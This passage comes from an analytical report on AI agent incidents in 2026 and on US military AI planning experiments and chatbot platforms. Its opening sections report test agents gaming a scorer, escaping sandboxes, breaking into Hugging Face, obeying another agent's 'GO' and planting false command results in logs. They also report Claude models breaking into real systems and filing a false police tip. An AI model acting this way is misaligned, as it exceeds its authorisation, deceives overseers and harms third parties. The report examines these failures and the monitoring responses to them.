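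On 8 July an agent stuck on one of these tasks managed to leave messages in a software library that the sandboxes shared, and other agents began to reply. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) has the best figures. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

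The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scoring software to check how each agent obtained its flag. They broke into Hugging Face mostly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the break-in did not help them.

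METR inferred this motive from the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. That is better evidence than the Replit agent's confession, because the agents wrote it before acting and nobody was accusing them of anything. But there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected passwords for other systems. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports that they also used four accounts on four other public services, one of them as a relay. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or on its products, but it called the incident a "warning shot".

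### Claude on live systems

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. In each, the test's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet. One model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that this model stopped during part of its run, after recognising that the account it had entered was unrelated to the exercise.

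Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

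On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about a real killing through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

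Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic classes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The Philadelphia tip looks more like the result of a careless assignment. Anthropic had let the agent practise on a live site, and the obvious example task on a page for tips is to send one.

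### How these cases differ from a coding error

The Replit agent damaged the project it was supposed to be building. The agents at Hugging Face completed a series of difficult steps correctly in pursuit of a passing score. The PocketOS agent falls between these two cases, because it found a way past an obstacle but then deleted the database by mistake.

A more capable model should make fewer blunders, but it may also find more ways around a restriction. The Hugging Face agents got past both written instructions and enforced limits. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in its software. Enforced limits still protect better than written instructions, but they are also software, and an agent that finds a flaw in them may get past them.

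Training may make this worse. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced the behaviour. Armed forces would want an agent to keep working when a network is damaged or data is missing, but they would also have to make sure it stopped when it should.

Cooperation multiplied the effect of one agent's discovery. Suppose each of 1,000 isolated agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way around a restriction. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and on average only one gets through. If the agents can exchange messages, one success is enough to get all 1,000 through. The formula for expected harm still gives the right average if the error rate includes this sharing, but testing agents one at a time would give a rate that is far too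 low.

The agents also took orders from one another, both to hold and to proceed. One paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, after writing that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, though the other agent had no authority to give it. A soldier under weapons hold, by contrast, has to know who may lift the order.

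A minority of agents read the messages, called the activity unethical and left. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in.

Agents had planted false command results in at least 96 of the transcripts, which put even the logs of their actions in doubt. The examples METR saw were small, obvious tests aimed at the scoring software. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An investigator would still need a copy of the logs that the agents could not access.

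### Tests and ordinary use

OpenAI ran these agents with fewer safeguards than its products have, to measure what the models could do. The agents also had unusually large reasoning budgets and, in many cases, impossible tasks. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's rate of attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The four break-ins by Anthropic's models also happened in hacking tests without the usual safeguards, though Anthropic's October report also covers internal use.

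The 700 attackers came from the 1,200 agents that used the message board, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so the results don't show that more than half of all agents will join an attack. Anthropic's figures could make the risk look too low. Anthropic found only the four break-ins in about 481 million transcripts, but its search included many agents that would have had neither the opportunity nor a reason to break into anything.

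Most military staff work would resemble the ordinary products more than the tests, but military hacking might not. A unit that attacks enemy networks can't use an agent that refuses to hack, so it would have to remove some of the safeguards that were removed in the tests. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War*, an opinion column, describes Claude as part of a Pentagon command platform that helped identify targets for airstrikes on Iran. If so, a wartime system used the same family of models, but that isn't evidence that an agent there exceeded its task. The disclosures can't show how often a military agent would exceed its task, or whether military supervisors would notice sooner.

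A military unit that removes an agent's refusals can still monitor the agent. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires such monitoring for all tests and training in which its stronger models use tools. It has also isolated its sandboxes further, paused some training, and begun rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken.

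Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic is also changing its training and has cut live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that looks for attempts to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Allies, adversaries and the time to explain

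A planning agent on a military network could face the same kind of obstacle. Suppose it needs an allied port's unloading capacity, but the figures are on an allied server that it has no permission to read. If it uses a password it finds in a shared folder, the plan may turn out better, but the ally's security staff will see an intrusion from an American account and may cut the connection that the rest of the operation depends on.

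Harm can also reach organisations that have nothing to do with the task. One of Claude's victims was a security company that had automatically collected Claude's code to scan it for malware. Similarly, during an exercise, an agent that has been told everything is simulated may attack a real network if somebody connects the wrong cable.

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, but OpenAI came forward five days later. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" about OpenAI, another American AI company. A rival government that found a Pentagon agent in its defence ministry's network, working through third parties'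 accounts, would have much less reason to believe that, since a state that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident.

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the attack to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. An intrusion by a military AI agent would be harder to explain away, because it would come from a state's own armed forces. Under the rules on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for its armed forces' conduct even when they exceed their orders.

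The companies were slow to find out what their agents had done:

| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, when OpenAI linked it to its agents | 9 days |
| False tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 7 October, when Anthropic told the police | 81 days |
| Earliest Claude break-ins disclosed in July | April | July, in Anthropic's search | About 3 months |
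| Fourth Claude break-in | January | August, in a further search | About 7 months |

Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not detected the models' activity, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know what those actions meant. A military headquarters that changes shifts twice a day could easily lose a warning in the same way.

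Faster alarms help only partly, because agents can take many actions before staff respond. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The agents took roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over five days, an average of about 70 every half hour.

After an agent has been stopped, investigators still have to work out why it acted. OpenAI and METR published their explanations on 26 August, more than a month after OpenAI had admitted its role, and METR's team used about $400,000 of computing for its part. In a military crisis, the other government might want an answer the same day. The most convincing proof of an accident would be the agent's complete logs, which an armed force would be very reluctant to give to the country it had just broken into.

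## The US Air Force's planning experiments

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has given similar planning problems to its own personnel and to AI tools, and for some rounds it has published results for both. Most of the civilian failures lack such a human comparison. In the Replit case, for example, nobody knows how often a human developer would have broken Lemkin's freeze, so it is unclear whether the agent did worse than a person would have.

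The Air Force calls these experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Most of the people taking part are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign them to targets during a fight. The service has divided command and control into 52 separate decisions, 13 of them in battle management, and hopes to have a small AI tool for each, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Most rounds test one decision:

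| Round | Date | Decision | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | April 2025 | Which actions against a given unit or object are possible, permitted and desirable | Four companies; US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH-2 | July–August 2025 | Which weapon to use against a target | Six companies; US battle managers |
| DASH-3 | September 2025 | How to carry out the action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft | Six companies; US, Canadian and British personnel |
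| MASH | May 2026 | All three in sequence | Six companies; US Air Force and Space Force personnel |
| DASH | July 2026 | "Posture and Sustain Assets" | Several companies; US Air Force and Space Force personnel |

The Air Force's own programmers also competed in at least the first four rounds. In DASH, a course of action is the answer to one problem, such as how to strike a target or where to send aircraft that have lost their home base, whereas at Fort Polk it meant a plan for a whole brigade.

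DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes a procedure in which battle managers first play through a simulated battle with their usual tools to set a human baseline. Developers then spend two weeks writing software and testing it in further simulations, with feedback from the battle managers. The scenarios vary, so the crews can't rely on remembered answers. But they always work without AI first, so some of the software's apparent benefit may come from the extra practice they have had by the final runs. The Air Force could check this by having some crews play the final scenario without the new tools.

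### DASH-1 and errors "on par" with people

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first round. Crews using the tools made decisions seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the project, said machine errors were "on par with human error".

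Cannon didn't specify whether he meant the number of errors or the error rate. Suppose people alone give 20 valid answers and 5 wrong ones, an error rate of 20%. Software that gave three times as many valid answers at the same error rate would give 60 valid and 15 wrong, so officers would have three times as many wrong answers to catch. If it instead made the same number of errors, it would give 60 valid and 5 wrong, an error rate of under 8%.

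### How DASH-2 became "400 times faster"

In September 2025 Major General Robert Claude, a member of the project team, told reporters that people in DASH-2 had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI had produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) worked out the speeds:

**people: 960 seconds ÷ 3 plans = 320 seconds per plan**

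**AI: 8 seconds ÷ 10 plans = 0.8 seconds per plan**

The AI was 400 times faster per plan (320 ÷ 0.8). But a battle manager with one target needs only one good plan, and the wait for a set of options fell by a smaller factor of 120, from 960 seconds to 8. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who took over the project from Cannon, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and offered 30 times as many. He may have been measuring a different part of the process.

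Checking the plans could use up much of the time saved. If an officer needs two minutes to check a plan, generating ten and checking only the top-ranked one takes just over two minutes. Checking all ten takes more than 20 minutes, which is longer than the human staff took to write three.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No crew can read that many, so the tools ranked the solutions by how well they fit the commander's intent and the situation. The error rate among the top few solutions therefore matters most, and the Air Force has not published it.

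### Infrared weapons under cloud

Claude also said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked. His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, is a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target in cloudy weather, when the sensor may not be able to detect it. An officer would immediately notice a plan that sent tanks on an air mission, but this error is harder to catch because the infrared weapon might be the right choice on a clear day.

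Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some answers were wrong because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. He added that a person would consider the weather automatically. Similarly, at the Command and General Staff College, gaps in the agents' instructions led to gaps in the briefing. An error caused by missing weather data is not an invention, despite The War Zone's headline, so a check for hallucinations would probably miss it.

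Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the official statement on DASH-2, leaves out the weather errors and describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. This doesn't necessarily contradict Claude, because the battle managers may have made many mistakes too. They had to consider Army missile defences, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber tools, and several found this difficult. But the Air Force didn't publish the battle managers' error rate, so it's unclear whether both they and the software were very accurate or both were poor.

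The only percentages released from DASH-2 concern one company's tool. About 70% of its recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. If Ohlund is right, the fix would have cut invalid recommendations from about 30% to under 10%, which means more than two-thirds of the errors had the same cause.

Errors with a shared cause also come in clusters. A tool without weather data could perform perfectly during a week of sunshine and then fail everywhere that a bank of cloud covers.

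### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people in DASH-3 took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard.

Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The Air Force deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put the crews under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. Because real performance data is classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations.

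People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The crews often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, but "the computer does not forget," Ohlund said. So DASH-3 was partly a test of remembering unfamiliar documents. Planners who had spent years with the same aircraft and weapons would probably do much better than 48% on a routine strike.

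The best tool also depended on preparation by its developers, who had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. In a war, new data would keep arriving from many units, and somebody would have to keep preparing it.

Another reason to expect less than 97% in practice is that the Air Force reported the best of seven teams' tools, and the best score in a group usually includes some luck. Suppose all seven tools were equally good and produced viable plans 85% of the time. If judges scored 30 plans from each, the top score would average about 93%, and it would be at least 97% (29 out of 30) in almost three experiments out of ten. Luck can't explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but a buyer should want to know how the same tool did on a second test. The average score of all seven tools would also be a fairer comparison with the human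 figure, which doesn't seem to be the score of the best crew.

Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that his team observed no hallucinations, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many outputs the team checked. As a rule of thumb, if a check of *n* outputs finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 outputs. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields. DASH-3 therefore provides little evidence about whether developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described.

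### Who decided that a plan was viable

The Air Force hasn't published who judged the plans, how many they judged, what standard they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. Judges who knew might have been stricter or more lenient with the software's plans. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point. Judges might disagree on whether such a plan should pass, since an officer could finish it but nobody could carry it out as written.

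The Air Force also set the scenarios and supplied the data. If the judges used the same tables of missile performance as the tools, a tool that followed the tables would score well even if the figures were wrong and its plan could fail against an enemy's defences in a war.

Fuller results may exist. In March 2024, the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* offered companies a controlled report on an earlier experiment in matching weapons to targets, which they could access only by following special instructions. For DASH-2, the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* listed decision speed and accuracy among the measures and said government stakeholders would receive the results.

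### Purpose-built tools and general agents

The Air Force hasn't disclosed what kind of software scored 97% either. In *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds* (Osborn, 2026), Ohlund mentions language models and "agentic workflows" when discussing the 2025 experiments, while a colleague also credits a lot of "solid coding". Raft, one of the companies that took part in DASH, combined a decision engine with AI agents and language models. Raft announced a 99% success rate in identifying and responding to hostile formations (*Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, Defense and Munitions), but this is the company's own figure, for a narrower task than writing a course of action.

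Developers built or adapted many of the DASH tools for one decision and one set of data. A program that ranks weapons using a table is more like DART, the Gulf War scheduling program, than like Claudius. It can be badly wrong if the table omits weather, but it won't give in to pressure or search for passwords. A general language-model agent can attempt jobs that nobody programmed it to do, and it can fail in all of these ways. A high score for a purpose-built planner is therefore weak evidence about an assistant that an officer sets up on GenAI.mil, even if both contain a language model.

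The DASH tools also mainly made recommendations, which people accepted or rejected, so the experiments show little about how such software would behave if it were allowed to issue orders.

### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tools in an experiment called MASH. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, one kind recommended actions against a target, another ranked the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third added the support needed to carry it out. Tools from different companies exchanged data through software from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

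Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a task that took his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before was now fast enough that they could do five or six. The laboratory's lead for the experiment also reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of courses of action. But Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that data analysis was still under way, and he gave no error rates.

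Error rates matter more in a chain of tools because a mistake in the first step can spoil the rest. If errors are independent and no later step corrects them, a chain of three tools that are each right 97% of the time is right about 91% of the time (0.97³). If each tool is right 70% of the time, like the one in DASH-2 before its fix, the chain is right 34% of the time. At 97% per step, a chain covering all 13 battle management decisions would be right only 67% of the time. People could correct errors between steps, but this would slow the chain down.

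The next round took place in July. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) offered each company at most $36,000 and stated that the aim was not to buy finished software. The decision, "Posture and Sustain Assets", seems from its name to have concerned positioning and supplying forces. In September, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reported that the organisers' veteran operators had designed the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement during the battle. Developers and crews could see measurements of each run as it happened. The account gives no accuracy figures for people or machines, so DASH-3 is still the best public comparison.

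### Comparing an agent with the people it replaces

An agent that gets 10% of its plans wrong would be an improvement on a crew that gets 52% wrong, and a step backwards from one that gets 5% wrong. To predict the effect of introducing an agent, a headquarters needs both error rates for the same job, and it needs to know how many plans each would produce:

**change in bad plans = (AI plans × AI error rate) − (human plans × human error rate)**

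Suppose a crew writes three plans an hour and gets 52% of them wrong, as in DASH-3, so it produces about 1.6 bad plans an hour. A tool that writes 60 plans an hour with a 3% error rate produces 1.8. If the headquarters uses all 60, it gets slightly more bad plans than before, but also far more good ones. If it still uses only three plans an hour, it gets a bad one about every 11 hours.

The crew's 52% error rate applies to unfamiliar problems under heavy time pressure. A headquarters that used that rate to justify replacing experienced staff on routine strikes could make its results worse. The headquarters would also have to account for existing checks, since colleagues and commanders catch some mistakes in human plans before anyone carries out the plans.

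Battle managers may be less able to catch an AI tool's mistakes when it suggests options outside their expertise. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for keeping AI to narrow uses, where operators have a good idea of what the results should look like. The DASH tools are attractive partly because they go beyond what operators know. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he would normally think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He also said that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. A battle manager who knows infrared missiles will probably consider cloud cover, but may not know when a satellite is the wrong choice.

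## Military chatbots and agent platforms, 2023 to 2026

The Air Force tested its DASH tools with small groups of trained operators. Far more US military personnel use AI through general-purpose chatbots, and many now build their own agents. Between 2023 and 2025 the services ran several competing chatbots, and in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a single platform for the whole department. Officials regularly announce how many people use these systems, but they have published almost nothing about how often the systems are wrong.

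### Task Force Lima, 2023–24

In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima to develop and evaluate uses of generative AI across the department. The services were wary at first. That September the Space Force's technology chief, Lisa Costa, told members in a memo to stop using ChatGPT and similar tools, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Many of the task force's early ideas were modest. One was to summarise people's email so they didn't have to read every message, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’* (2024). The task force's commander wanted to weigh such uses against the "blind spots" that could undermine them. One blind spot of an email summary is that readers can't tell which messages it left out without checking the inbox.

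Task Force Lima closed in December 2024, when its parent, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), recommended spreading its work among other offices. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists the problems the pilots had. Models gave false answers and couldn't explain them, and the department had few good ways to test the models. Even the most advanced pilots were short of computing power. Approval procedures designed for older networks were too slow for software that changed every few months, and staff risked leaking information by typing it into commercial chatbots.

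This is an outdated description of what models can do and a poor basis for estimating today's error rates, but the shortage of computing power has continued. In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that neither the department nor industry had enough capacity (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He wanted staff to use models no larger than the job requires. That would save money, but it could raise the error rate because smaller models generally make more mistakes.

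### NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and the Army's block

The Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot for the Pentagon's unclassified network, in June 2024. Leaders wanted to give troops an approved tool so they wouldn't put sensitive data into public ones. More than 80,000 airmen and Space Force members tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the department eventually used it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*.

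The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) warned users that the chatbot could produce false answers and made them responsible for checking. It also banned them from entering classified, export-controlled, medical or personal information. NIPRGPT had no access to systems outside its authorised boundaries, but the FAQ describes no filter that would stop a sergeant from pasting in a soldier's medical history. The ban seems to have depended on people following a written instruction, which they can fail to do.

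Few public accounts describe specific NIPRGPT errors. One user told Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) that the chatbot could write code to automate office tasks, but that a person had to debug it by hand. A wrong date in a summary is harder to notice than an error that stops a program from running, because the summary still reads smoothly.

The Army developed its own chatbot, CamoGPT, in the summer of 2024. By early 2025, about 4,000 people a day were using it for tasks such as writing training programmes and translating, according to WIRED's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials*.

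In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, although the Air Force had approved it. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a survey had found soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk. One veteran campaigner for better military IT said that in 35 years he had never heard of such a ban.

Four months earlier, CDAO had recommended expanding NIPRGPT and CamoGPT to prevent leaks. The two positions are compatible because an approved chatbot keeps data away from commercial services, but people may also trust it with material they would never have typed into a public one.

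The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025. It had planned to do so in 2026, but the contract was ending and GenAI.mil had launched on 9 December. Users had three weeks to move their work. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, the Air Force gave them no export tool, their chat histories would disappear, and uploaded files would not transfer automatically. Official documents should already have been stored elsewhere, but a unit that depended on a particular set of files and prompts had to rebuild it in those three weeks.

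The stated reasons for closing NIPRGPT were administrative, so the closure is not evidence that the chatbot failed. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in January 2026 the Army was still using CamoGPT to test agents, while directing the whole service to GenAI.mil for everyday work.

### Ask Sage and overlapping tools

The Army was also paying for a commercial product, Ask Sage, which passes a question through several programs, some of them not language models, that check one another's work before a person sees the answer. The company and Army officials told Breaking Defense (2024) that the person using the tool was still the "first and last line of defense". Catching errors therefore depends mostly on the user.

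The Army made Ask Sage the basis of its Enterprise LLM Workspace in May 2025. The platform wrote the U.S. Army's article *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, according to its headline. Use was free for 30 days. After that, soldiers needed a token from their organisation to subscribe, and the number of tokens was limited. The subscriptions fell under a five-year contract worth up to $49 million. CDAO soon spent another $10 million to offer the service to combatant commands and Pentagon offices, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025).

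BigBear, a defence contractor, announced on 10 November 2025 that it would buy Ask Sage for $250 million. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which does much the same thing for free, 29 days later. Hunterbrook's *Did The Pentagon-OpenAI Deal Kill BigBear?* quotes Ask Sage's founder, Nicolas Chaillan, calling this "beyond stupid, wasteful and moronic". Both Chaillan and Hunterbrook, a news outlet linked to an investment fund, may have had money at stake.

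He had a point about waste, and AI companies had made a similar complaint about NIPRGPT. Overlapping tools also make it harder for users to learn from each other. If an officer at one base finds that a chatbot keeps misreading a supply form, users of the other chatbots won't hear about it unless somebody collects such findings. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the Pentagon did not yet do this systematically for its AI purchases. It is also unknown what the Air Force's research laboratory learned from its own Ask Sage project. When 404 Media requested the records, the laboratory sent many pages of blacked-out documents.

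A single platform should make it easier to report a fault and fix it once, but every headquarters that uses the same model is exposed to the same mistakes.

### The Army's memo on its new battlefield network

Chiulli was also responsible for a much more alarming assessment, this one of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a battlefield network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders and hosts applications from many companies. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others.

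On 5 September 2025, Chiulli wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk", because an enemy could probably gain lasting access without anyone noticing. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) gives the details:

- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
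- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws awaiting review.

The last of these is hard to interpret, because automated scans often flag weaknesses that nobody could exploit. The first two matter more for agents. An agent normally works with the permissions of the person or account running it, so an agent on the prototype could also have opened everything, much as PocketOS's agent could delete a disk with a token intended for web domains. Without logs, an investigator would have had to rely on the agent's own explanation of what it did.

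Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said the company had dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, but this did not address the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of the process of finding and fixing weaknesses.

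Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, was more specific. He told Washington Technology (*Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025) that the company had since turned on features that its software already had but the first prototype didn't include. If so, the memo was right about the prototype and the repair was fairly easy, but the company had delivered a first version without the enforced limits it had available. Similarly, Railway offered narrower tokens that PocketOS didn't use.

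After trials with two divisions, the Army announced in June 2026 that the NGC2 programme was moving from prototype to delivery, with Anduril leading work on the shared data layer (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the work falls under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion.

### GenAI.mil and its user numbers

GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini. Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The platform handles sensitive information but nothing classified.

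The Pentagon had also planned to offer Claude. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. In August a federal judge called these actions "illegal and baseless", but Claude was not among the models announced days later.

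Officials said GenAI.mil had 1.2 million users in April 2026, 1.5 million in June and almost 1.7 million in July, the last figure reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). On 22 September, James Mazol, a senior research official, still put the number who had ever used it at 1.7 million. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the higher figure in its headline. Both figures can't be current, because a platform can't have more users in one week than it has ever had. Mazol may have been repeating the July figure.

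The reported growth rate is less reliable than the total. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the number of personnel using commercial AI tools had risen from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June, an increase of 1,775%. But the Air Force counted 700,000 people who had used NIPRGPT before it closed, and starting from that number, the increase is about 114%. Many of those people probably tried NIPRGPT only once, so the true growth in regular users may lie between the two percentages. GenAI.mil partly replaced tools that people already had, so the 1,775% figure overstates the growth.

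The total number of people who have used a chatbot also doesn't show how many rely on it. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) describes all 1.5 million as daily users, but Mazol said in September that about half a million people used it "pretty much every day". The article is more reliable when it notes that the Pentagon has disclosed no error rates or assessments of output quality.

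### A hundred thousand agents in five weeks

Google added Agent Designer to the platform on 10 March 2026 (Kelly, *Gemini for Government*, 2026). A user describes a task in ordinary language and the software builds an agent to do it. By mid-April, users had built over 103,000 agents and run them in more than 1.1 million sessions, each a single use of one agent by one person, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*, 2026). Popular agents draft after-action reports, which record the lessons of an operation, or staff estimates of what an operation would need. Others describe images or analyse financial data.

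The official gave a current rate of about 180,000 sessions a week. The average since launch was 220,000 a week (1.1 million sessions over five weeks), so some of the early use was probably people trying it out. The current rate is fewer than two sessions per agent per week. Since a popular agent can have thousands of sessions, a large share of the agents must be almost unused.

Low use limits the harm an agent can do, but it also makes errors harder to find. If 5,000 people a week use the same report-drafting agent, somebody will probably notice that it always leaves out injuries, and one correction fixes it for all of them. If a captain builds an agent for one monthly report, the only person who ever sees its output may be the captain, who also wrote the faulty instructions.

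Pentagon officials answered such worries by pointing to their testing team and to the platform's Impact Level 5 security authorisation. That authorisation certifies that a system protects sensitive unclassified data. It does not cover the accuracy of the system's output, such as the number of trucks in a staff estimate. Breaking Defense reported the officials' assurances alongside a civilian case in which Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, reportedly tried to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again, causing a 13-hour outage. Most of the popular Pentagon agents only produce drafts, so they could not do that kind of damage.

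### Reports to Congress in five hours

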